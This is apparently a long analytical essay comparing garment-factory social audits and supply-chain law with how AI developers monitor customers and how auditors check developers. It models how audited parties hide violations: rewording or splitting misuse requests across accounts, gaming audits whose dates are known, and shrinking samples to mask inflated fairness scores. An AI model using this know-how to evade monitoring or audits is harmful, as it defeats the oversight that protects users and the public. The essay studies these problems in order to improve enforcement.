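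In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause against two fashion brands, in a dispute over whether the brands had made their suppliers repair on time and had made the repairs affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. Both brands settled, and the tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL reported that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, as Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* explains, so they escaped public embarrassment. Even so, the clause gave workers' representatives a way to make a brand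 pay, which no ordinary supplier code does.

Critics object that factories carried too much of the cost. The contract obliged brands to make repairs affordable but left each brand to negotiate how, and the arbitration suggests that at least some suppliers didn't get the money. Another weakness is the Accord's deliberately narrow scope. A factory could install every sprinkler and still underpay its staff or sack union members. Akhter, Rutherford and Chu (2019), in *Exploring the system capacity to meet occupational health and safety needs*, similarly criticize the Bangladeshi government for concentrating on buildings after 2013 and largely ignoring other aspects of workers' health. The narrow focus also had an advantage. Engineers can agree on whether a column will hold, and a deadline is easier to enforce when both sides can tell whether the factory has met it.

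The hardest criticism to answer is that brands signed the agreement only after more than a thousand people had died in a building where their clothes were made. A successor agreement has since extended the model to Pakistan, but Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* concludes that no alternative to ordinary codes and audits has reached a significant scale.

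### Letting workers start the inspection

The Accord relied on engineers because a worker can't see whether a pillar is overloaded. But workers are the best witnesses to unpaid overtime or harassment, and the Fair Food Program, which began on Florida's tomato farms, is built around their complaints. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' organisation, persuaded large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart to sign binding agreements. The buyers pay a small premium per pound, which goes to the workers, and buy Florida tomatoes only from farms in good standing with the programme.

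Workers learn their rights from other workers during paid hours and can call a complaint line at any time. A separate monitoring body investigates complaints and audits the farms. If it confirms a complaint, the farm must fix the problem and may not punish the caller. A farm that refuses is suspended and can't sell to the participating buyers until it complies.

A complaint line backed by the threat of lost orders addresses two weaknesses of the social audit. Workers can use the line on the day a violation happens, so managers have no visit to prepare for. A worker who reports a violent supervisor can also expect the farm to remove the supervisor, and the farm loses orders only if it doesn't. The workers in Myanmar who lied to auditors had expected to lose their jobs if they told the truth.

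The evidence for the programme is weaker than its design. Most of the published record comes from the programme itself, and nobody has randomly assigned farms to it. Complaint numbers are hard to interpret because they rise both when conditions get worse and when workers start to trust the complaint line. The Florida tomato industry was also a favourable place to start, with a few large growers, a few large buyers and an organised workforce. A clothing brand with hundreds of suppliers in a country that represses unions would find the programme much harder to copy.

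### Laws that make buyers answerable

Both programmes bind only the buyers who sign. Several governments have tried to bind the rest by law. The UK Modern Slavery Act and the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act mainly require companies to publish what they do about forced labour, and a company can comply by describing its audits. France's duty of care law goes further. It requires large companies to make plans to prevent abuses by their suppliers, and it lets victims sue.

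The European Union adopted the most ambitious of these laws, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024 and has since narrowed it. The directive requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains and act on what they find. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In 2025 the EU postponed the first deadlines by a year, and in February 2026 it published a much deeper revision. The directive now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). Active, with $350 million in sales, would have been too small to be covered under either version.

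Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the new rules into national law (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026). The revision also reduced the fines (Exten-Wright, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, 2026). It deleted the duty to adopt a climate plan and limited the information that companies may demand from their business partners (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, 2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns for such laws, calls the revision a "massive rollback" but still regards what is left as a landmark.

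For someone injured in a factory, the most important loss may be the right to sue. The original directive required every member state to make companies liable in civil courts for breaching their duties. The revision removed that requirement. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) urges member states to provide for liability anyway. If they don't, a case like the one four Pakistanis brought against KiK will depend on national law, and public authorities will do most of the enforcement.

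The directive's effect will depend partly on what counts as having checked for abuses. If a clean social audit is enough, large buyers will order more audits and demand more paperwork from suppliers, at the suppliers' expense. The European Commission has been preparing guidelines for companies, and Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) describes the organisation's July submission on them.

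Trade law offers sanctions that reach the factory more directly. *How auto supply chains should prepare for EUFLR compliance* (McLoughlin, 2026) reports that an EU regulation will ban goods made with forced labour from the European market from December 2027, and that the Commission has already issued guidance on it. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can suspend the low tariffs for a single facility that denies its workers the right to organise. Social audits are worst at finding this violation, and the factory can't escape the penalty by changing customers within the same export market. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) recommends this mechanism as a model for Europe, where only four trade agreements since 2022 allow any sanction for serious breaches of labour or climate commitments.

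## Models of audit evasion and their predictions for AI

A factory threatened with losing orders can protect itself by following the code or by getting better at hiding its violations. Economists have modelled this choice, and a small example with invented numbers shows the basic problem.

### Follow the rule, break it or hide

Suppose a factory gains 10 by not paying for overtime and loses 100 in orders if an audit exposes it. An audit catches an open violation 30% of the time. If the factory spends 5 on a second set of books, the chance of being caught falls to 4%. Breaking the rule openly earns 10 − (0.30 × 100) = −20 on average, while hiding the violation earns 10 − 5 − (0.04 × 100) = +1. Following the rule earns 0, so the factory breaks the rule and hides the violation.

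The table shows what happens when the buyer changes one number at a time.

| | Starting point | Audits catch 60% of open violations | Penalty of 150 | Audits catch 6% of hidden violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it openly | −20 | −50 | −35 | −20 |
| Break it and hide | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Doubling the detection rate for open violations might take twice as many auditors, and it wouldn't change this factory's behavior because the factory was never going to break the rule openly. A penalty of 150 makes compliance the best option, and so does catching 6% of hidden violations instead of 4%. Catching more hidden violations may be cheaper if a few workers are willing to talk off-site.

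A moderate penalty can improve a factory's audit record without improving its compliance. With the other numbers unchanged, the factory breaks the rule openly if the penalty is below about 19, hides the violation if it is between 19 and 125, and complies if it is above 125. A buyer that raised the penalty from 10 to 100 would find violations in 4% of audits instead of 30%, but the workers would still not get their overtime pay. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) derives two thresholds of the same form for penalties in AI training.

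The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a high fine with few inspections deters as well as a low fine with many, and costs less (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016, *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*). His argument seems to favour very large penalties. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, replied that the highest fine is not always best, because higher fines also make offenders spend more on hiding, which is wasteful. Dechenaux and Samuel find that the highest fine is still best when inspections are a surprise, but not always when the inspector announces them.

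Punishing concealment is also difficult. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2004) argues that such penalties discourage offenders from hiding violations, but encourage those who still do to cover up the hiding too. He expects more from investigations that exploit people's mental limits and the fragility of their agreements to lie. For example, an auditor might ask a coached worker whether he went to the pagoda on Sunday.

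### How more auditing can make a factory less safe

In the example, the factory either hides or doesn't. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models a factory that chooses how much to spend on hiding and how much on preventing harm. In this model, more auditing can make the factory more dangerous.

The model has one buyer, one factory and one audit. The buyer decides how hard to audit, and the factory decides how much care to take and how much effort to put into hiding. A safe factory passes the audit, and so does an unsafe one if the auditor misses the danger. The buyer refuses to buy from a factory that fails. If the buyer unknowingly buys from an unsafe factory, it risks a disaster that damages its brand. The factory may bear part or none of the disaster's cost. The price is fixed in advance, and each extra unit of auditing, care or hiding costs more than the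 one before.

Let *a* be the chance that the audit exposes an unsafe factory that hides nothing, *r* the chance that the factory is safe, *h* the chance that hiding defeats the audit, and *m* the factory's profit on the order. If the factory bears none of the cost of a disaster, its expected profit is

*m* × [1 − *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)] − cost of care − cost of hiding.

The factory benefits from taking care only because an unsafe factory may fail the audit, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *h*). More auditing raises *a*, which encourages care. But it also gives the factory more reason to hide, which raises *h*. If *h* rises fast enough, *a*(1 − *h*) falls, and the factory takes less care than before.

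More auditing backfires when C′(*h*) > (1 − *h*)C″(*h*), which Plambeck and Taylor call the backfiring condition. Here *h* is the probability that hiding works, C(*h*) is the cost of hiding, C′ is the cost of a little more hiding, and C″ is how quickly that added cost rises. If C(*h*) grows with the square of *h*, the condition reduces to *h* > ½, so more auditing backfires when hiding works more than half the time.

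For illustration, take a profit of 10, a cost of care of 10*r*² and a cost of hiding of 4*h*². The factory's best choices are:

| Auditing effort (*a*) | Chance the factory is safe (*r*) | Chance hiding works (*h*) | Chance an unsafe factory fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7% | 23% | 15% |
| 40% | 11.1% | 44% | 22% |
| 60% | 9.7% | 68% | 19% |
| 70% | 6.3% | 82% | 13% |

Auditing works as intended up to a point. If the buyer pays for more auditing beyond that point, the factory becomes both more dangerous and more likely to pass.

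Only *a* × *m* affects the factory's choices here, so cutting its profit by a third has the same effect as cutting auditing by a third. At 60% auditing, either cut would raise the chance of a safe factory from 9.7% to 11.1%. Plambeck and Taylor find that, under the backfiring condition, a buyer may get more care by paying less or by committing in advance to audit less. The published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* adds that publicising failed audits or lending money to suppliers can also backfire. Publishing audit results may make auditors more careful, as one told Human Rights Watch, but it also gives factories more to lose by failing and so more reason to hide problems.

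Penalties can also fail because the buyer adjusts its auditing. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples, the factory has to compensate the buyer for harm to workers. Because this partly insures the buyer, the buyer cuts its auditing effort from 62% to 38%. The chance that the factory is safe falls from 36% to 28%, and the factory's profit rises.

In another example, the buyer drops any factory it catches hiding. Hiding then works 71% of the time instead of 93%, but the chance that a factory is safe falls from 10% to 9.5%, because a factory that may lose the contract anyway has less reason to prevent a disaster. But a fine for hiding always leads factories to take more care in this model.

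Buyers would be unwise to cut prices because of these results. The main model assumes that the factory has enough money for any care worth paying for. When Plambeck and Taylor instead give it a fixed budget and no disaster costs of its own, neither the buyer's auditing effort nor the factory's profit margin changes how it splits the money between care and hiding. Real factories with thin margins may be closer to this case, and a price cut could leave them with less to spend on safety.

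How often auditing backfires depends mostly on how often factories succeed in hiding problems, which nobody has measured well. Plambeck and Taylor rely on anecdotal evidence that the condition for backfiring is common. Transparentem found deception at most worksites in the investigations it has disclosed since 2019, but those sites are not a random sample. Nike concluded in its 2012 sustainability report, quoted by Supply Chain Digest (2017), that monitoring often "only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems".

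Gap's experience suggests that pressure doesn't always backfire. A factory has more reason to hide violations when it fears losing a valuable customer, just as it would if its profit on the order rose. But Gap's failing factories improved after Gap threatened to leave, even in the independent audits, so hiding probably didn't work well enough there for the pressure to backfire.

Taylor recommends making it less worthwhile for factories to hide violations. Newswise reports that his proposals include penalties, hotlines for workers to report hazards, and help with production schedules. A hotline raises the detection rate for hidden violations, which needed to rise by only two points in the first example.

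### Schedules that the audited party can learn

A factory can hide violations more easily if it knows when to hide them. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* models a problem that arises at an unknown time and that only the audited party can see. The best policy is usually to audit at random. A fixed schedule is better only if hiding isn't very effective and the audited party can't afford to correct the problem itself. Even random visits must be kept secret, and *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2014) examines what changes when someone may warn the firm.

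Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a fairness score for its AI system in 12 successive periods. In some periods, an auditor checks the report against the true score. A company that knows the schedule can report honestly in those periods and add 0.05 to its score in all the others. This strategy defeats all five auditing policies they tried. If the auditor draws the audit dates in private, the company can no longer be sure of escaping detection.

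The company can also hide an exaggerated score by choosing a smaller sample. For a score near 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the auditor allows for chance differences of about 0.03, so an exaggeration of 0.05 is detectable. With 100 cases, the allowance is about 0.10 and the same exaggeration passes. An auditor can prevent this by refusing small samples, but that would not catch a company that lies only between audits.

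*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits. Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector can't, and a greater willingness to inspect may then not restore deterrence. A record that lists only violations would hide missed audits, because they would look the same as clean ones.

### Auditors and buyers with reasons not to find out

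So far the auditor has reported whatever it found. An auditor that earns money from the factory compares the fees it would lose by being honest with the penalty it risks by being lenient. If *p* is the chance that honesty costs it the client, *F* the future profit from that client, *q* the chance that someone discovers its leniency, and *S* what it would then lose, leniency pays when

*p* × *F* > *q* × *S*.

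Suppose a factory hints at 50 more audits, each worth $300 in profit, so that *F* is $15,000. One auditor estimated that clients retaliated against honest reports in about a fifth of his cases. At that rate, honesty costs the audit firm $3,000 on average. If the chance of discovery is 1%, leniency pays unless being discovered would cost the firm more than $300,000. If backchecks raise the chance to 20%, that threshold falls to $15,000. The Gujarat reform both lowered the chance of retaliation (*p*) and raised the chance of discovery (*q*).

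Large audit firms should be harder to pressure, because one client matters little to them and a scandal could drive away many others. But this deterrent works only if misconduct is discovered and the firm has future profits to lose. Those profits are small where competition has pushed fees down to the cost of a hurried visit.

A factory can also offer the auditor a bribe. The buyer can prevent this by sending its own staff to do the audit, but they cost more than an outside firm. *Responsible Sourcing Under Supplier-Auditor Collusion* uses this trade-off to explain why many brands still rely entirely on outside auditors, and recommends that brands lobby governments for heavier penalties for collusion.

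The buyer may also prefer not to know about violations. Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of a serious violation, the press would have a 5% chance of exposing it, and exposure would cost the buyer 1,000. Not looking costs the buyer 0.20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 on average. Suppose too that if the buyer learns of a violation, it has to drop the supplier, at a cost of 100, because a scandal over an ignored report would be much worse. Looking then costs 0.20 × 100 = 20 on average, even if the audit is free. With these costs, the buyer is better off not knowing unless the chance of exposure exceeds 10%.

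*Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks* (Zhang, Aydin and Parker, 2019) studies this problem for a network of suppliers. When a supplier fails an audit, the buyer must either correct the violations or drop the supplier, and both are expensive. Under some conditions, the buyer does best to stop auditing early. When it focuses on suppliers further up the chain, it should start with the least valuable one it hasn't audited.

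*Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains* (Chen, Qi and Dawande) finds that competition leads buyers to avoid auditing a supplier they share, although auditing it would be best for their combined profit. Sharing the cost of a joint audit solves this problem. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits* gives another reason for buyers to act together: a factory with many buyers may not mind losing one. In the opening example, a factory that could replace 60% of the lost orders would face a penalty of 40 instead of 100, and hiding would earn it 3.4 instead of 1.

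### New values for AI

The same calculations apply to AI, but with very different numbers.

A factory auditor may see one working day in a year, whereas a developer's software can examine every request that reaches the developer's own servers and leave human reviewers to concentrate on the suspicious ones. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen) analyses this kind of two-stage search. Detection still depends on the share of activity the developer sees multiplied by the share of violations it recognises. Software that examines every request but recognises only 30% of violations does no better than the auditor in the opening example. The developer sees none of the activity when open-weight models run on other people's computers.

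The developer's greater advantage is that it can act before the customer gains anything. By the time an auditor finds unpaid overtime, the factory has shipped the clothes, but a developer can withhold an answer. For example, a fraudster might gain 10 from an answer and be able to replace a lost account for 1. If the developer recognises 95% of such requests but only closes the accounts after answering, each attempt earns the fraudster 10 − 0.95 = 9.05 on average. If it also withholds the answers to the requests it recognises, the average falls to (0.05 × 10) − 0.95 = −0.45. Blocking can therefore work on people whom no penalty would deter.

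However, an AI customer can hide a violation more easily than a factory can. A factory that hides teenage workers needs everyone who saw them to stay silent, while a customer can reword a request, invent a legitimate purpose or divide a task among several accounts without telling anyone. If a disguise lowers the fraudster's payoff by 2 and reduces the chance of recognition to 20%, an attempt has an expected payoff of (0.80 × 10) − 0.20 − 2 = 5.8, even with immediate blocking. Some disguises will also make the answer less useful, a drawback that a factory doesn't face when it forges records.

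The value of an account varies widely among users. A fraudster can abandon one and open another, while a company that has built its product on one developer's model may need weeks of work to switch. That company has more reason to comply, but also more reason to hide violations. It may have to choose between screening its own users carefully and producing convincing paperwork about screening, much like the choice between care and hiding in Plambeck and Taylor's model. If rival developers or open-weight models will serve the company just as well, the threat of losing even a large account is weak.

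A developer that would lose revenue by dropping a large customer may also prefer not to look for violations, since it loses nothing from those it never discovers unless someone else exposes them. A contract with zero data retention may meet a customer's legitimate need for privacy and also keep the developer from finding some violations it would rather not know about.

When the developer is the audited party, the auditor's position is less secure than in the factory trade because there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year in profit from one of them and expects to keep the work for five years. If an honest report carries a 20% chance of losing the contract, it costs the auditor $400,000 on average. With a 2% chance that anyone discovers a lenient report, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter one, which could be more than the auditing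 firm is worth. If another team repeats a quarter of the tests, raising the chance of discovery to 25%, a penalty of $1.6 million is enough.

The developer also controls much of the evidence, and it can easily recognise an auditor who uses a special research account or asks unusual sequences of questions. But its engineers can probably find new jobs more easily than a garment worker in Myanmar can, so the developer may find it harder to keep them quiet.

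### Six predictions

The first four predictions concern developers and their customers, and the last two concern developers and their auditors.

1. On its own servers, a developer will catch a larger share of violations than factory auditors do, provided that a single request or short conversation gives the violation away. Outsiders could test this by planting such requests and counting how many the developer blocks. Auditors in Gujarat reported only about a third of the excessive pollution readings under the old rules, so a developer that blocks fewer than that has wasted its advantage. This prediction rests on theory alone.

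2. When a developer gets better at recognising a violation, some customers will disguise it or move to a route with less monitoring. The developer's own count will then fall further than the harm does. To test this, researchers would need a measure of harm from outside the developer, such as reports from victims. Some factories responded to more frequent audits by moving work to unauthorised subcontractors, which supports the prediction. The stronger claim that more checking makes customers less careful overall rests on theory alone.

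3. A customer who brings in a large share of revenue will get more warnings and more time than a small customer who commits the same violation. A fair comparison would have to look at repeated violations of equal severity, because large customers may also be better at correcting their mistakes. The sportswear company Active kept ordering from factories with open violations when replacing them was difficult. But Active was paying those factories, so the extension to customers who pay the developer is theoretical.

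4. The threat of losing access will change the behaviour of customers who depend on one developer, and will mostly relocate those who can easily switch. If customers with cheap alternatives are just as likely to stop after a warning, the prediction is wrong. It has support from Gap's suppliers, which responded most to threats when they faced strong competition for its orders.

5. Auditors whom a developer chooses and pays will report fewer serious problems than auditors whom someone else assigns and pays, if nobody repeats their tests. The difference should shrink when a second team reruns a random sample. The cleanest test would give both kinds of auditor the same version of the same model. The Gujarat experiment supports this prediction more directly than factory evidence supports any of the others, although its auditors measured pollution.

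6. Developers will do better on audits whose dates and tests they know in advance than on tests they can't anticipate or recognise. For AI, this rests on theory and simulation alone. The difference may be modest, since advance notice reduced recorded violations by no more than about 8% in the factory data. It should be largest for things a developer can change quickly, such as the settings of a safety filter, and smallest for things it can't, such as whether it ran a particular test months earlier.

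## How AI developers enforce usage policies, by their own reports

Nearly everything the public knows about how AI developers enforce their usage policies comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules, some enforcement totals and accounts of selected cases. Outsiders have no dataset comparable to the 16,795 factory audits that Short and colleagues analysed, which limits how well anyone can test the predictions.

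### The rules in late 2026

Both companies revised their policies in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's new version took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, based partly on misuse the company had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

The part of Anthropic's policy most like a supplier code sets duties for customers whose products could seriously affect someone's life. It covers recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. A qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before the customer acts on it or passes it on as advice. The customer must also tell the person it affects that AI produced it. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that are wholly in that person's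 favour, such as paying an insurance claim. If a customer connects Claude to equipment that could injure people, someone qualified must be able to stop it at any time, and the limits on the equipment's speed or force must not depend on the model.

The rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are similar but less detailed. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and migration without human review. They also may not offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers with national security, intelligence or law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval before they start, as do intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models.

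OpenAI used to approve far more applications in advance. According to its changelog, developers submitted their applications for review in early 2022. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait for the result, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, relying instead on "automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations". In factory terms, it replaced certification with continuous monitoring. It has now brought back prior approval for the customers it considers riskiest.

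### From sign-up to ban

The first check is the customer's location. Neither company serves every country, and Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Anthropic also runs two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, through which customers can apply for looser safeguards. A security firm that wants Claude's help attacking its own systems therefore has to show who it is, but someone with malicious intentions can avoid that check by not applying.

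Once a customer is using the model, developers monitor it mostly with automated classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the developer can block the answer at once. Anthropic now states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. This is sensible, because a nurse asking about lethal doses may trigger the same filter as someone planning a poisoning. User reports supplement the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

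Staff then decide what to do about the account. OpenAI considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has done it before, and it may tell the user the reasons for its decision. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's enforcement rules with the previous version and found that the new rules add warnings and limits. Rijo also found that Anthropic now needs only to suspect a violation to act, whereas before it acted if it "learned" of one.

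The two changes complement each other, since a suspicion justifies a warning better than it justifies a ban. They also give Anthropic the intermediate penalties that the sportswear company Active never used against its factories. But the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to start with a warning, and its published totals count only bans, so outsiders can't tell how often it warns customers first. Nor can they test prediction 4, that the threat of losing access will change the behaviour of customers who depend on one developer, without figures on what customers did after a warning.

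A banned user can appeal to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic takes appeals through an online form, and OpenAI takes them by email or through its support staff. Anthropic also lets banned users of its individual plans log in to export their data.

### Two influence operations

The developers also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one apparently run from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

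Russians were running a campaign in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Their front was the Social Research Center, which had a fictitious leader, Mia Clark, and publicly studied the Indian diaspora in the region. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center's local employees did genuine research and apparently had no idea they were working for Russians.

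The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaign, although they did have it write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The internal reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, so OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the centre and were not just observing it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026).

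OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other, earlier cases in which account owners had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed the precautions they took to avoid discovery. This is like a factory manager showing an auditor the records he meant to hide. OpenAI was lucky to get this evidence, and no developer can rely on customers to keep writing such things down, especially after publishing how it caught earlier ones.

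The operators' reports are weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved, because people tend to exaggerate their successes to their bosses. But there was some evidence from outside those reports. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government publicly denied it. Few campaigns get more than 2 out of 6 on OpenAI's scale of impact, but OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, the first time it had rated any operation that high.

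The Iranian operation scored 4. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles. The earliest article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month it announced the bans. OpenAI may have taken less than 15 months to notice, since the operators may not have used ChatGPT at first. But a request to tidy up an article about Iran looks like ordinary editing, even under continuous monitoring. Prediction 1, that developers will catch a larger share of violations than factory auditors do, covers only violations that are evident from a single request or short conversation, so it probably doesn't cover this one.

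### Who checks a threat report

Journalists can sometimes test part of a threat report. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Fortune (2026) then contacted people named on the institute's website. One supposed author had not known that the site was using her name, and other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the accusation and says it is a legitimate think tank. Fortune's reporting supports OpenAI's account of the website, but Fortune couldn't check the link to Russia in the same way because OpenAI holds the evidence from the accounts.

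The reports also give some support to prediction 2, that customers will move when a developer gets better at recognising violations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to the people behind one that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) added that such activity is seldom limited to one platform or one AI model. So at least some banned customers carry on elsewhere. How many is unknown, because people who gave up after a ban would not appear in a later threat report. These cases also don't show whether harm fell by less than the developers' counts did, which is the most important part of the prediction.

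### What the totals leave out

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, has the fullest enforcement figures. The table adds figures for the previous half-years from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
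| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. As with the counts in factory audits, the rise may reflect more violations, better detection or stricter enforcement. Anthropic also doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so readers can't tell what share it banned or whether that share changed.

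The total combines very different offences. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries. The usage policy also prohibits paying with stolen cards, reselling access and using Claude's answers to train another model without permission. These rules protect Anthropic at least as much as the public. A ban for using a stolen card counts the same as a ban for designing a weapon, just as an unmarked aisle counted the same as a blocked fire exit in the factory data. The total also counts accounts rather than people, so a spammer who opens 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 to it.

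The table doesn't show how many of Anthropic's bans were mistakes, because only about 3.5% of the banned accounts led to an appeal. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the ones people appealed, the number of mistakes would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a fraudster who can open another account, but some innocent users will also have given up without appealing. Anthropic could estimate the error rate with a backcheck, by having someone independent decide a random sample of bans again, including those that nobody appealed.

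The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in the same half-year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Anthropic decided both the bans and the appeals, so there is no outside judgment to compare its decisions with.

The largest gap is the number of violations that nobody noticed. Testing Prediction 1 requires that number, but outsiders aren't free to plant test requests to get it. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. The companies have a good reason for these rules, because a tester and an attacker look alike in the traffic. But the rules also mean that an outsider who wants to check how well a developer enforces its policy needs the developer's permission or risks a ban. These totals can't be used to test Prediction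 3 either, that large customers get more warnings and more time, because the developers don't break them down by customer size.

Figures on child sexual abuse material are somewhat better, because companies send each report to an outside organisation, the American clearing house known as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Classifiers that look for new material produced another 13%. Developers may be much better at recognising material that someone has already identified, or known images may simply be more common.

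OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period, more than eight times as many, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That could mean more users, more abuse per user or better detection, and the totals don't show which. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows the standard templates that EU law now prescribes for this kind of reporting. The templates should make companies easier to compare, although Anthropic's version covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

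### Rules that show in the text and rules that don't

Developers run the same classifiers on customers' usage every day, so there is no audit day to prepare for and advance notice hardly matters. But they see only what the customer sends and what the model answers, and have to guess the rest, while a factory auditor can check in person whether a fire exit opens.

| Rule | What the developer can see | What it can't see |
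|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit content (Anthropic) | The request and the answer, which are the whole violation | Nothing that matters |
| No sustained, needless cruelty towards the model (Anthropic) | The whole conversation | Perhaps the user's purpose |
| No searching for weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's permission (Anthropic) | The code and perhaps the target | Whether the owner agreed |
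| No fake journalists (both) | The invented biography | Whether it goes to an editor or into a novel |
| Human review of high-stakes decisions (both) | The model's recommendation | Whether anyone read it before the customer acted |
| Telling people that AI was involved (Anthropic) | Usually very little | What the customer told them |
| An emergency stop for dangerous equipment (Anthropic) | The commands that the model sends | Whether the stop works |

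Breaches of the rule against cruelty to Claude, new in November 2026, are about as visible as breaches can be, since the victim, if there is one, is the model. Claude can enforce the rule by ending the conversation, which will remain the main response, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). The company limits the rule to extreme cases "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, so someone still has to judge the user's purpose, and a researcher testing how the model responds to abuse may write the same words as a bully.

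The duties on high-risk uses are the hardest to check from traffic. Suppose a letting agency sends 500 rental applications a month to Claude and asks it to rank them. Anthropic can see the applications and the ranking, but not whether a qualified member of staff considered each case, approved them all without reading them, or never opened the list. If the agency also asks Claude to write the rejection letters two seconds after the ranking, there was no time for a proper review. But if the agency sends its letters from another system, Anthropic can't distinguish an honest agency from a negligent one by their traffic.

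The harm here falls on an applicant who lost a flat and may not know that a model was involved. Applicants can't complain about a missing review if they don't know there should have been one, so the duty to disclose matters more than it may seem.

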